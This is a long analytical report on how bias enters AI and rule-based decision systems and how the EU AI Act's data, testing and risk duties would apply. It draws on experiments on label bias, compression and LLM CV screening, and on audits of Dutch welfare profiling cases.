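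Ceccon and colleagues give no thresholds for how much bias is too much. They acknowledge that numbers alone may not show whether data are corrupted or accurately reflect real differences between groups. A model might rank women less reliably because managers mislabelled them, or because the features capture less information about women's work. The measures require data on the relevant characteristic for each person, so a provider that wanted a profile for ethnic origin would first have to meet the conditions of Article 4a.

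Nobody has a general theory to fill these gaps. *Position* (2026), a paper on the science of training AI models, argues that developers still cannot predict which changes to the data would produce the behaviour they want. They measure bias after training and correct it by trial and error. Article 10 nevertheless requires them to predict which biases are likely to lead to discrimination. For now, the most dependable way to do this is probably to train the model and test it for bias.

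### What the results mean for Article 10

Article 10 requires data to be representative but mentions labelling only as one of the practices that a provider's procedures must cover. If Ceccon and colleagues are right, this emphasis is somewhat misplaced. The software firm in the CV-screening example could add thousands of applications from women, meet the representativeness requirement and still reproduce the retail chain's prejudice.

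The duties in points (f) and (g) to examine data for bias and correct it can make up for this if authorities apply them to labels as seriously as to missing groups. For example, before accepting a larger data set as a remedy, an authority could insist that the firm check its old labels. Ceccon and colleagues similarly recommend trying several target variables to find the one least likely to carry label bias.

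Representative data remains important for testing. Ceccon and colleagues suggest that providers use scarce, carefully labelled records from disadvantaged groups mainly to evaluate models. This fits Article 10(3), which also covers testing data. A provider with 200 well-labelled applications from disabled people may learn more by testing on them than by adding them to a training set of 50,000.

Biased test labels hide a model's bias, as they did when the CV firm tested its tool. *Whence Is A Model Fair?* (2025) points out that developers usually split one data set at random into training and testing data, so both tend to contain the same bias. The experiments avoided this by changing the labels only in the training and validation data.

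Missing groups still matter, and Ceccon and colleagues explicitly warn against using their results to neglect inclusion. Even after they removed 80% of the women from the Adult training data, more than 2,000 remained, whereas a small employer's data might include only 20. Leaving out a group also does little harm only if the features predict the outcome in roughly the same way for that group as for everyone else, which may not be true for applicants with foreign degrees or long periods of parental leave.

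The experiments have other limits. The researchers changed labels at random, whereas real managers might underrate mothers in particular, or only applicants for senior posts. Most of the models were simple ones trained on tables of data, and none of the data sets concerned hiring. Removing 80% of a group and changing 20% of its labels also can't be compared on a common scale, so the results can't establish how much of the discrimination in real systems comes from underrepresentation and how much from biased labels.

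The researchers did not alter the test data, but it already contained some bias. In the chest X-ray data, software had extracted the diagnoses from radiologists' reports, and any errors in the reports or the extraction remained in the test labels. The experiments therefore measure the harm that the researchers added to an unknown amount already present.

### The same data with different models

Other researchers have kept the data fixed and changed the model. In *Rethinking Bias Mitigation*, Dooley, Dickerson and colleagues (2022) trained 29 neural network architectures (arrangements of a network's layers and connections) for face recognition. They used photographs from two large collections, balanced between men and women. They also varied the settings, for a total of 355 training runs.

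For each test photograph, they counted how many pictures of other people the model judged more similar to it than a picture of the same person. They then compared the average counts for men and women. Among the reasonably accurate models, the correlation between the disparity between the sexes and overall error was weak, at 0.11 in one collection and 0.29 in the other, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. A developer who chose the most accurate model could easily have passed over a much fairer one that was nearly as accurate.

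Dooley and colleagues then ran an automated search for architectures that were both accurate and fair, and found several that did better than most of the standard ones. They also tested the new architectures with an older technique that deliberately changes some training labels of the group that the model recognises better. With one architecture, the disparity fell from 2.18 to 0.03, although the error rate rose from 3.3% to 5.2%. With another, the disparity rose from 1.96 to 4.50 and the error rate from 3.2% to 12.4%. The effect of a change to the data can therefore depend on the model.

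Experiments by Dooley and colleagues show that some architectures produce larger disparities than others from the same photographs. The researchers go further and describe bias as inherent in the architectures, which their results do not quite support. The photographs could still contribute to the disparities, because even with equal numbers of men and women, they may differ in lighting, age or make-up. To rule this out, the researchers would also have had to vary the photographs.

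More recent work confirms that design choices affect bias, though often by only a few percentage points. In *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*, Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026) compared methods of reducing bias on seven image data sets. Among other choices, they varied the optimizer, the procedure that adjusts a model's parameters during training. On a set of celebrity photographs, the gap in accuracy between men and women ranged from 6.8 to 7.9 percentage points depending on the optimizer. On another set of faces, the gap between ethnic groups ranged from 2.3 to 3.6 points. The best optimizer for one set was not the best for the other, so a provider cannot look up the fairest one in advance.

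Tan and colleagues also found that most specialised methods did not reliably beat an ordinary model with well-chosen settings. They recommend randomly altering the training images, such as by rotating them, which made the models more accurate overall. This technique helped the worse-served group on six of the seven data sets and made no difference to it on the seventh. However, it widened the gap between the groups on five, because the better-served group gained more. A provider that measured only the gap would therefore reject the technique in those cases, even though it helped almost everyone.

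In several tests of models that interpret images and text, larger models were not consistently fairer. From the smallest version to the largest, the average gap across the tests rose from 3.9 to 7.3 points in the LLaVA family but fell from 10.5 to 3.2 in the Gemma 3 family.

These effects are small compared with the 47 points that Ceccon and colleagues added to the gap in the chest X-ray data. But the comparison favours the view that the data is to blame, because Ceccon and colleagues could make every favourable label in a group wrong, while Tan and colleagues were choosing between training methods that any competent developer might use.

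### Privacy and compression

Some design choices that seem unrelated to fairness can make a model less accurate for some groups than for others. One is differential privacy, a technique that limits what a model can reveal about any one person in its training data. It caps each record's influence during training and adds random noise. *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2019) found that this reduces accuracy much more for underrepresented groups. A model trained this way to classify faces by gender was much less accurate for Black faces than for white ones, and the gap was larger than without differential privacy. A model has few examples to learn from in a small group, so limiting each record's influence reduces accuracy more for that group.

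*Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy* (2020) describes one case in which differentially private training reduced accuracy by 7 percentage points for well-represented classes and by 68 for an underrepresented one. On the Adult data and a Dutch data set, however, the minority did not always lose more accuracy. The result seems to depend on the model, the size of each group and how varied the group is. Recital 67 expressly leaves room for privacy-preserving techniques, but a provider that uses one to protect applicants should compare the groups again afterwards.

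Compression raises a similar problem. Developers shrink models to run faster or on cheaper hardware, by deleting some parameters (pruning) or storing each one less precisely (quantization). Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues (2020), in *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models*, trained a network to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities. Deleting 95% of its parameters lowered accuracy only slightly, from 94.7% to 93.4%. But the share of men it wrongly classified as blond rose by half, from about 0.9% to 1.4%, while the same rate for women rose by only 6%. Blond men made up less than 1% of the training data.

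Hooker and colleagues conclude that compressing a model amplifies bias against underrepresented groups, but their figures are mixed. The total error rate rose by about a quarter for both sexes, and the share of blond people the model missed grew more for women than for men. The difference by age was clearer, with errors rising by 36% for older people and 21% for younger ones.

Quantizing language models has similarly uneven effects. *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models* (Hua, Lotfi and Chen, 2026) tested 50 quantized models on 13 sets of questions about social bias. Up to 21% of the answers changed from biased to unbiased or the reverse, but the overall bias scores hardly moved because the changes cancelled out. Bias rose by as much as 18.6% for some groups and fell by up to 14.1% for others. *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias* (2026) reports that, in the same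 study, answers about which the original model was uncertain were three to eleven times more likely to change.

Researchers have not settled which kind of compression is safest. *Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness* (2026) cites two direct comparisons in which pruning was riskier than quantization, but also evidence that moderate pruning need not increase bias. Developers can reduce the problem by accounting for bias during compression. For example, *Fair-GPTQ* (2025) adds a bias penalty to a common quantization method.

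Article 10 would not cover bias introduced by compressing a model, because the training data stay the same. A duty to check for it would have to come from the Act's rules on risk management and testing. That duty would work only if the provider tested the compressed version it sells, since results from the full model may not apply to it.

### Language models that screen CVs

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) had 14 language models, released between May 2023 and April 2026, act as hiring managers. They wrote pairs of applicant profiles that were identical except for the name, which was typical of either Black or white Americans, and matched them to about 6,000 real job advertisements. Each model judged 24,024 pairs, answering only "yes" or "no" to whether an applicant should get a telephone interview.

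GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, produced a yes 2.1 percentage points more often for white names than for Black names. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured white names. Nine favoured Black names, by between 0.4 and 3.0 points, though two of these results are no longer significant after correcting for the number of tests. In a similar comparison of men and women, GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.9 points, while ten of the twelve later models favoured women, by up to 5.8 points. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no significant preference in either comparison.

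Gao and colleagues attribute the reversal to changes in the later stages of training, in which developers shape how a model responds. This is plausible, but they did not test it. The later models also learned from different data, so the experiment shows that the choice of model matters but does not separate the effects of data from those of design.

The claim of a reversal between generations is also less certain than it looks, because the older generation consists of one model. Earlier findings on that model's family also conflict. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) describes an experiment called JobFair, which used real, anonymised CVs and found that GPT-3.5 was biased against men in healthcare, finance and construction. The direction of a model's bias may therefore depend on the CVs and on how the question is worded.

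Which sex a tool favours makes little difference under EU law, because marking someone down for a man's name can also lead to direct discrimination. A provider that corrects for the prejudice it expects, without measuring the tool's actual bias, could make that bias worse.

The provider of a hiring tool also has to measure bias again whenever it changes the underlying model. Punzi and colleagues describe market pressure on providers to adopt the latest technology, and an upgrade could reverse the direction of a bias even if the tool's own data and code stay the same. Testing the tool with identical CVs under different names is an easy but partial check.

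### Simulating a feedback loop

All these experiments stop once the model has made its predictions. In *Bias in Algorithms* (2022), the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights simulated what can happen next in predictive policing. Officers record more crime where the software sends them, and those records are then used to update the software, creating a feedback loop like the one at the benefits agency. The agency found that such loops can form easily, and that differences in how readily people report crimes can distort the predictions further.

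This simulation shows why the result of a test that finds no bias before sale may not last, but it cannot establish how often police forces in Europe create such loops, because its designers chose the rules it follows. A neighbourhood that gets too many patrols in the third year may have looked ordinary in the original training data, and a provider could find the problem only by comparing the software's predictions with crime figures that do not depend on where the patrols went.

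## Audits of systems in use

An audit of a working system can show what happened to real people, which a laboratory experiment cannot. But an agency's data, rules and staff all affect the same decisions, and an auditor can rarely change just one of them to see what happens. Some of the best-documented European cases concern Dutch welfare agencies.

### The student-grant risk profile

Between 2012 and 2023, the Dutch education agency DUO used a risk profile to help choose which students to check for misuse of a grant for those living away from their parents. Some students claimed the grant while still living at home, so DUO sent inspectors to the addresses of those it selected.

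The profile did not involve machine learning. As Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025) explain in *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*, DUO used a short formula:

risk score = education factor × (points for distance and age + adjustment)

The education factor was 1.2 for the lowest levels of vocational education and 0.8 for university. Young students who lived close to their parents received the most points. An adjustment of up to 30 points depended on a student's recorded ages and how long they had lived away from home. DUO rated a score of 60 or more as high risk.

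Suppose two 21-year-olds each lived three kilometres from their parents, which gave each of them 65 points, and neither had an adjustment. The one in basic vocational education would have scored 78, which was high risk, while the one at university would have scored 52, which was not.

DUO's formula did not use ethnic origin, but two of its three main factors, type of education and distance from parents, were strong proxies for it. *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024), by Algorithm Audit, a Dutch non-profit that DUO had asked to investigate, counts students as having a non-European migration background if they or a parent were born outside Europe. In 2014, 63% of students in basic vocational education had such a background, compared with 13% of university students. The share was 42% among students who lived within a kilometre of their parents and 11% among those who lived more than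 50 kilometres away. Older students more often had a migration background but received lower scores, though this did not cancel out the effect of the other two factors.

### Searching for disadvantaged groups without demographic data

DUO had no records of its students' ethnic origin. Holstege and colleagues therefore tested whether a clustering tool could find disadvantaged groups without such records. The tool works as follows:

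1. It starts with all students in one group.
2. It picks the group whose members differ most in the outcome, here whether DUO rated them high risk.
3. It splits that group in two according to education, age and distance.
4. It keeps the split if both parts are large enough and at least one has an average outcome as bad as the original group's, or worse.
5. It repeats this with the groups it has not yet tried to split.

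A tool that searches for differences will find some by chance, so the researchers formed the groups with 80% of the data and tested them on the rest. The profile did not assess the 34,050 students whose distance from their parents was unknown, so the researchers left them out. The other 214,599 students fell into three groups. Holstege and colleagues then used figures from the national statistics office to estimate how many students in each group had a non-European migration background.

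| Group | Students | Rated high risk | Estimated share with a non-European migration background |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: university students, mostly far from their parents | 56,354 | 3% | 10% |
| 2: mainly higher professional education | 123,203 | 19% | 17% |
| 3: more vocational students, closer to their parents | 35,042 | 50% | 41% |

The tool was almost bound to find groups with different risk ratings, because it grouped students by the same three facts that DUO used to score them. Anyone who read DUO's scoring table could have predicted much of the result. The tool also could not show that the third group contained many students with a migration background, which the researchers learned only from the statistics. The researchers present the tool as a starting point for human experts, which seems right. It would probably be more useful for a model with hundreds of features, which is too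 complex to read like a table.

### What the migration statistics showed

The statistics office supplied totals, rounded to the nearest ten, for groups of students, so DUO never had to hold data on any individual's origin. Algorithm Audit used these totals to follow the 2014 students through the whole process.

| Stage in 2014 | Students | Share with a non-European migration background |
|---|---|---|
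| Received the grant | 248,650 | 22% |
| Rated high risk by the profile | 42,800 | 36% |
| Selected for a check | 2,810 | 63% |
| Inspectors found no misuse | 1,570 | 46% |
| Inspectors found misuse | 1,240 | 86% |

The disparity grew most after the profile had assigned risk scores, when DUO employees went through the list in order of score and chose by hand whom to check. Among students rated high risk, they selected about 11.5% of those with a non-European migration background and 2.3% of everyone else.

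The profile explains part of the rise from 22% to 63%, but the manual selection seems to explain most of it. Algorithm Audit's figures imply that about 32% of the selected students would have had a non-European migration background if employees had selected the same proportion from every background within the high, low and unknown risk bands. Employees started at the top of the list, where the share was higher. But even if all the high-risk students they selected had come from the highest category, the figure would have risen to only about 38%.

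Erasmus Magazine's *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought* (2024) reports that these students were 6.2 times as likely to be selected, and attributes this to manual selection. But the figure also includes the effect of the profile, because it compares them with all students of Dutch origin who received the grant.

The audit could not establish why the manual selection was so unequal. Algorithm Audit found no sign that individual officials were prejudiced, and pointed out that their instructions may have been responsible. For example, officials did not send inspectors to student houses, and they considered whether a student was registered with relatives. Prejudice remains a possible explanation, however, because a government-commissioned report found that as early as 2010, before the profile existed, employees mainly selected vocational students with surnames that did not sound Dutch,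 according to Erasmus Magazine's *Government apologises for discrimination by DUO in fraud detection*.

The last two rows of the table imply that inspectors found misuse in about 60% of their visits to students with a non-European migration background and 17% of their visits to others. A defender of the checks could argue that DUO focused on the group in which misuse was more common. Algorithm Audit replies that the many findings in this group are largely the result of excessive checks, which explains the number of findings but not the higher rate per visit.

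The rate of misuse found per visit is also unreliable evidence of a real difference. Officials had already chosen these students because their circumstances looked suspicious, and DUO itself decided what counted as misuse, sometimes after little more than a talk with the neighbours. It lost one in four of the court cases that students brought. A random sample could have shown whether the difference was real, but DUO's samples were too small. The audit did establish that students with a non-European migration background were three times as likely as those of Dutch origin to have a visit that found no misuse.

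An auditor who looked only at the overall ratio in Algorithm Audit's figures for 2019 would have found no bias against students with a non-European migration background, who were rated high risk at 0.9 times the rate of other students. But many recent migrants had parents with no known address, so the profile gave them no score. The Dutch-born children of non-European migrants usually did have a score, and they were still more likely than others to be rated high risk.

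The government apologised in March 2024 for indirect discrimination and later announced €61 million in compensation. According to DataGuidance, the Dutch data protection authority found that DUO had based its criteria on "experience and common sense" without an objective justification. No training data were involved, so the discrimination entered when DUO chose the features and again when its employees used the scores.

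### Is a hand-written profile an AI system?

The AI Act would probably not have applied to DUO's profile. It defines an AI system as one that "infers" from its input how to generate outputs, and Recital 12 excludes systems based on rules defined only by people. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) likewise exclude software that follows fixed, human-programmed rules without learning, reasoning or modelling.

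The exclusion seems the better reading, because DUO's profile only looked up numbers and multiplied them. The same guidelines do include expert systems, such as early programs for medical diagnosis that drew conclusions from rules supplied by doctors, and DUO's table also recorded what officials believed from experience. But an expert system combines rules to reach conclusions that nobody wrote down in advance, which the profile did not do. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice can settle the question.

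Holstege and colleagues nevertheless list the AI Act among the laws that prohibit this type of profiling. That claim is doubtful even if the profile counts as AI, because the profiling does not clearly fit any of the practices the Act prohibits.

Lawyers have criticised how the European Commission's guidelines distinguish AI systems from other software. Data Protection Report's *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025) finds that the guidelines worsen the contradictions in Recital 12 about human-written rules. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties' *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* objects that the guidelines treat long-established use as a sign that a system is not AI.

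One passage that could matter a great deal for discrimination appears to exclude some systems that use linear or logistic regression, which are standard statistical methods for predicting an outcome from several features. Lenders have used logistic regression for credit scoring for decades. If the exclusion covered every such model, many credit scores would fall outside the Act, even though credit scoring is on its high-risk list. The legislature can hardly have intended that, so the exclusion probably covers only systems that speed up other calculations.

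The Act sensibly excludes simple rules, because otherwise it might regulate ordinary spreadsheets. Such rules are also easier to challenge, because people can read them. But in DUO's case, this readability did not help for more than ten years, because the agency did not evaluate the profile and students did not know how it worked.

The gap in the Act's coverage is probably large. Xenidis (2025), in *Legal protection against algorithmic discrimination in Europe*, reports that public bodies seem to use simpler automated decision systems more widely than AI they have developed themselves, which is often still experimental. An agency could also avoid the Act's duties by replacing a learned model with a hand-written one, though equality law and the GDPR would still apply.

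If a court treated DUO's profile as an AI system, the profile would probably be high-risk. Annex III covers systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits or to reclaim them. DUO could have argued that the profile only selected people for inspection, but it could not have used the exemption for minor tasks, because the profile evaluated individuals.

Even then, Article 10 would have done little, because DUO had not trained a model. The risk management duty in Article 9 and the impact assessment in Article 27 would have been more useful, since both require an agency to consider whom a system might harm. The manual selection would have remained largely outside the Act. Article 14 treats human oversight as a safeguard, but this selection by staff made the disparity much worse.

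Some critics would avoid the question of definition by ending data-driven profiling. Erasmus Magazine's *Stop DUO-style fraud detection, advises state commission* reports that in June 2026 a Dutch state commission on discrimination advised public bodies to stop such profiling, including by postcode, education or income. DUO had already switched to random checks. These may find less misuse per visit, but they treat everyone alike and give an agency data to measure misuse fairly.

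### The childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority's self-learning system for childcare benefits used nationality directly as a risk factor. Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021) describes a "discriminatory loop" in which the system more often flagged people without Dutch nationality as possible fraudsters, with no meaningful human oversight.

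Over six years, Dutch authorities wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud, most of them migrants or children of migrants, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). Many of the parents fell into debt, and the Dutch government resigned in 2021.

Both the algorithm, which helped decide whom officials examined, and the harsh enforcement policy under which officials demanded money back contributed to this harm. A fairer model would have spread the investigations more evenly, but the repayment demands would have been just as severe. The public accounts do not show how many of the parents would have escaped accusation if the tax authority had removed nationality from the model.

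A similar system would clearly count as AI today because it learned from data, and it would almost certainly be high-risk because the authority used it to reclaim benefits. Several duties would have exposed the problem. The provider would have had to list nationality as an input in the technical documentation and explain why it was included. The rules on feedback loops in Articles 10 and 15 would also have applied.

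The Racial Equality Directive does not cover nationality, so the tax authority might have argued that using nationality was not direct discrimination on grounds of ethnic origin. Its use would still have put ethnic minorities at a particular disadvantage. A provider could not ignore nationality under Article 10 either, because the duty in that article also covers harm to fundamental rights.

This case fits the Act best, but it also took the least skill to check, because anyone who read the list of inputs could have questioned the use of nationality.

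### Amsterdam's attempt to remove bias

In 2019 Amsterdam began designing Smart Check, a model to select welfare applications for further investigation. The city wanted to avoid another scandal, and hoped to investigate fewer people, find a higher share of incorrect applications and treat vulnerable groups fairly. It later gave journalists the model's code and ran their tests on its own data.

Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes the city's model, which used 15 features, including an applicant's assets and earlier benefits, but not sex, nationality or age. The city trained it on about 3,400 past investigations. More than half of these cases carried the label "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. The city admitted that the label was open to interpretation.

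Before using the model on anyone's benefits, the city ran it on recent applications and had experts check the ones it flagged. The comparison between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants depended on the metric.

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
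| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants did worse on the first three measures, while Dutch applicants did worse on the last because flags against them were more often mistaken. The city chose the second measure to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

It also tested its own caseworkers, which organisations rarely do. They had the opposite bias and were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. The Act does not expressly require this comparison, but without it a city cannot tell whether a model would reduce bias or increase it.

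The city then reweighted the training data. Among applications that had deserved investigation, it gave less weight to those from people with a non-Western nationality and more to those from people with a Western one. It did the reverse for applications that had not deserved investigation. On the test data, the gap in wrongful flags between the two groups almost disappeared. But the gap between full-time parents and other applicants grew, and so did the difference in how often a flag was mistaken.

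In the summer of 2023 the city used the new model on live applications. Its bias reversed, and it was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. It was also 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. The model led to more investigations and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding incorrect applications. The city abandoned the project in November.

Lighthouse Reports could not determine why the bias reversed. The threshold was probably too low, because problem cases were much more common in the training data than among real applicants. That would explain why the model flagged too many people, but not why it wrongly flagged different people. The applicants may have changed, the subjective labels may have shifted, or some groups may have been too small for a stable result. The model had replaced the caseworkers during the pilot, so the city could no longer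 compare the two.

The numbers also warrant some caution, because the journalists saw only totals and the city could not fully reproduce its earlier results when it repeated parts of its analysis. The results were the same in substance, however, and the figures broadly matched the city's internal reports.

Smart Check would be an AI system under the Act, and very probably a high-risk one because it screened welfare applications. The city would be both provider and deployer. It had already done much of what the Act will require. It tested for bias, tried to correct it, assessed the impact on human rights and had staff review the model's advice. The Act's data duties might have helped with the original problem, since the past investigations did not represent ordinary applicants. But only testing in real conditions revealed the reversal. After a full launch, the city would have had to discover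 it through monitoring under Article 72, which does not expressly require a comparison between groups.

The pilot can be read as a failure because Smart Check did not become fair, or as a success because the city measured what it was doing and stopped within months, whereas DUO continued for more than a decade. The city's Algorithm Register entry, *Researchworthiness*, marks the model as out of use but still presents it as treating groups more equally than caseworkers did, and does not mention the pilot's results.

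A council of benefit recipients and their advocates had argued that the model was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The city removed some variables in response to their criticism but continued the project. A bias test could not have resolved the council's objection, which was to the system's purpose.

### When the label is wrong

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), by Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues, is the classic audit of a badly chosen label. It studied a commercial tool that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. The tool predicted how much each patient's treatment would cost, and hospitals treated a high predicted cost as a sign of serious illness.

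The tool did not use race as an input, and its cost predictions were about equally accurate for Black and white patients. But care for Black patients cost about $1,800 less per year than care for white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because Black patients had less access to care. At the score that led to automatic selection, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients averaged 3.8.

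Obermeyer and colleagues could go further than most auditors because they had the data to train new models. Black patients made up 14% of the highest-risk group when the models predicted cost, and 27% when they used the same data to predict the number of active chronic conditions. Because only the label changed, this comparison isolates the cause far better than the Dutch audits do. The study covers one tool in one country, so it cannot show how often developers choose a biased label.

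The researchers then worked with the developer on a label that combined cost and health, which reduced the measured bias by 84%. New York regulators asked the developer's parent company to show that the tool was not discriminatory or stop using it. In 2024 the US health department required healthcare providers to make reasonable efforts to identify decision tools that use characteristics such as race or sex as inputs, and to reduce the risk of discrimination. It is unclear whether the duty to identify such tools would have covered this one, which had no such input.

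Under the AI Act, the tool's classification would depend on who used it and how. It would probably be high-risk if a public authority used it to decide who could receive a healthcare service, or if a hospital used it and it counted as a medical device that needed outside assessment. But a private hospital that used it only to plan its care programmes could fall outside the Act's main duties.

If the Act had applied, its most useful provision would have been Article 10(2)(d), which covers assumptions about the data. The developer would have had to write down its assumption that cost represents medical need, and a doctor might well have objected. An ordinary search for errors in the data would have found nothing, because the cost records were correct.

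### Which systems receive an audit

These cases cannot show how common discrimination is, because journalists and researchers tend to investigate systems that already look suspicious and that they can get access to. Public bodies have to answer requests for information in ways that companies do not, so private systems are investigated less often. One such system is Meta's delivery of job advertisements, on which the Dutch equality body has ruled.

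A lack of findings can also mean that nobody has tested for bias. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never tested whether its welfare-fraud model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups, and the French family benefits agency confirmed that it had never audited its own model for bias. Rotterdam stopped using its model after journalists found that it disadvantaged women, parents and people who were not native Dutch speakers, among others. *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State*, by van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes, argues that the city could have identified these biases beforehand by examining the model's categories and the history behind them.

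To estimate how common the problem is, researchers would need to audit a random sample of systems, which requires a list of them. Xenidis notes that such databases are still underdeveloped. The Act will create an EU database of high-risk systems, which should help, but a hand-written profile like DUO's would not be in it. The Dutch Algorithm Register also includes simple rule-based tools, so it would be a better list to start with.

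## Interviews with providers and deployers

Audits rarely reveal what the people who built or bought a system knew about its bias, or why they did not look for it. For *Assessing High-risk Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) interviewed people who work with AI in five high-risk areas. FRA found that none of the providers and deployers assessed risks to fundamental rights in a structured way, though some tested for bias.

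### Who took part

The agency interviewed 38 people in Germany, Ireland, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden between summer 2024 and early 2025. The experts included academics, people from civil society and former developers.

| Area | Providers and deployers | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Asylum | 6 | 4 |
| Education | 5 | 1 |
| Employment | 4 | 3 |
| Law enforcement | 3 | 3 |
| Public benefits | 8 | 1 |

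FRA also spoke to 18 members of the public: parents in Sweden about AI that assesses children's reading, jobseekers in the Netherlands about recruitment tools, and people in Spain about software that helps police spot false complaints.

These numbers are too small to show how common any practice is, as the agency acknowledges. It also struggled to find people willing to talk, and organisations that had never thought about discrimination, or had something to hide, were probably less likely to agree. Those interviewed may therefore be better than average at dealing with discrimination. Interviewees spoke anonymously, which may have made them more candid but prevents anyone from checking their answers against their systems.

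The interviews took place before the Act's high-risk duties applied, so an organisation without a bias test was not in breach of them. The interviews also came before the July 2026 amendment, which postponed those duties. Practice may have improved since then, or organisations may have put the work off because of the delay.

Even a sincere answer may be wrong about how a system behaves. A deployer of a tool that rates prisoners' risk of violence and reoffending told FRA that two audits had found no bias related to the variables the tool used. But an expert said the tool seemed to systematically rate Roma prisoners as higher risk. Both statements could be true if the auditors never compared Roma prisoners with others. Someone would have to examine the tool's results to find out whether the expert is right.

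### How organisations test for bias

Interviewees in the employment sector had the most experience with bias. They mainly looked at gender, age, and nationality or ethnic origin, and one provider had also adapted its hiring tools for disabled applicants. FRA suggests that the choice of groups partly reflects the data that companies have, since they usually cannot collect data on religion or sexual orientation.

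One recruitment provider had no data on ethnic origin because applicants often leave it off their CVs, so it compared results by nationality. It admitted that this was a poor substitute. Many people from ethnic minorities are citizens, so comparing nationalities would probably understate an ethnic gap, as the surname test did for the lender.

A deployer in the employment sector removed applicants' addresses because they can reveal social class, and used their distance from the workplace instead. This may not have helped much, because distance can be a proxy too, as it was in the Evolv and Dutch student-grant cases.

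A recruitment expert described a more thorough check, which is to delete the gender column and then try to predict gender from the remaining data, much as Ceccon and colleagues did. If no method could predict gender, any model that used only those data would have to shortlist men and women at about the same rate. In practice, a prediction may fail only because the predicting model was weak. The expert also warned that removing one bias can increase another, especially for smaller groups such as women from a migrant background.

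Several interviewees did not know which fairness metric to use. One employer had learned to choose a metric that non-technical colleagues could understand, but added that "with 10 different other metrics you can tell 10 different stories". This is sensible for communicating with colleagues, but the metric that is easiest to explain may not reveal a disadvantage.

Testing did not always lead to action. Another deployer in employment measured bias by gender and age, which raised awareness but produced no new measures or policies. Article 10 will require providers, but not deployers, to act on what they find. Commercial pressure may not prompt action either. One provider told FRA that it had not developed internal guidelines because customers had shown too little interest in fundamental rights.

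### Looking beyond the training data

FRA lists eight measures that interviewees used against discrimination. Five concern the data and include making them representative, updating them regularly and keeping training data separate from testing data. The other three are regular bias tests, audits, and comparing the system's outputs with a human evaluator's. None of the eight concerns the choice of what to predict, which was the first mistake in the CV-screening example. Comparing outputs with a human's judgements can also hide bias if the human shares it.

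In one case, the deployer of a school system realised that its AI reading test might underrate children who spoke another language at home, because these children did not know certain words or references. It asked the provider to change the texts and to let teachers register second-language learners, so that teachers could interpret the results better. The deployer had found a problem in the test itself, which the provider might not have noticed in the training data.

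Some of these tests track eye movements, which makes them unsuitable for blind children and unreliable for some children with dyslexia or poor sight. More data would not solve this problem, and these children may need a different test. One provider in education had assembled its own data because existing data sets were too homogeneous. It said that most companies use existing data sets because they are cheaper and quicker.

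The police software for spotting false complaints analyses reports written by officers, and an independent expert feared that officers could introduce bias as they wrote them. These reports are input data, so Article 10 does not cover them. Experts also thought that the software might disadvantage immigrants and other people with limited language skills. An expert who had helped to develop the software replied that officers are biased without it too. That is a fair point, but it supports using the software only if someone measures bias both with and without it, as Amsterdam did with its caseworkers.

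Organisations may also lack the information they need to check a system for discrimination. A provider in the asylum field could not check for proxies because its developers had no access to the necessary data. Another system searches asylum interviews for security-related information, which officials pass to the security authorities. A deployer called this "a one-way ticket" because the authorities never report back, so the deployer cannot learn whether the system wrongly flags people from some countries more often than others.

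Interviewees in employment and public benefits also complained that they needed sensitive data to test for discrimination but did not know whether or how they could use it. Article 4a has since resolved part of this uncertainty, and its extension to deployers seems well targeted. However, several interviewees said they lacked the skills to run the tests, which Article 4a does not provide.

### Do they think their systems are high-risk?

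A provider that wrongly decides its system is not high-risk will skip all the Act's duties on bias, so this mistake could matter more than a poor choice of metric. FRA picked systems that looked potentially high-risk, but some interviewees disagreed or were unsure. Interviewees sometimes gave different answers about the same system.

Some of the interviewees' reasons have no basis in the Act. One interviewee thought a system was not high-risk because it processed no personal data, and another because safeguards had removed the risks. A provider in the employment sector thought its product was not AI because it did not use deep learning, though it accepted that even this simple system threatened fundamental rights.

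The provider of a reading test relied on the exemption for narrow procedural tasks, because the test was a small part of a larger system. This seems doubtful, because Annex III covers systems that evaluate learning outcomes, and software that rates an individual child's reading ability probably profiles the child, which would rule out the exemption. Others pointed out that a person makes the final decision, but this does not exempt a system that materially influences that decision.

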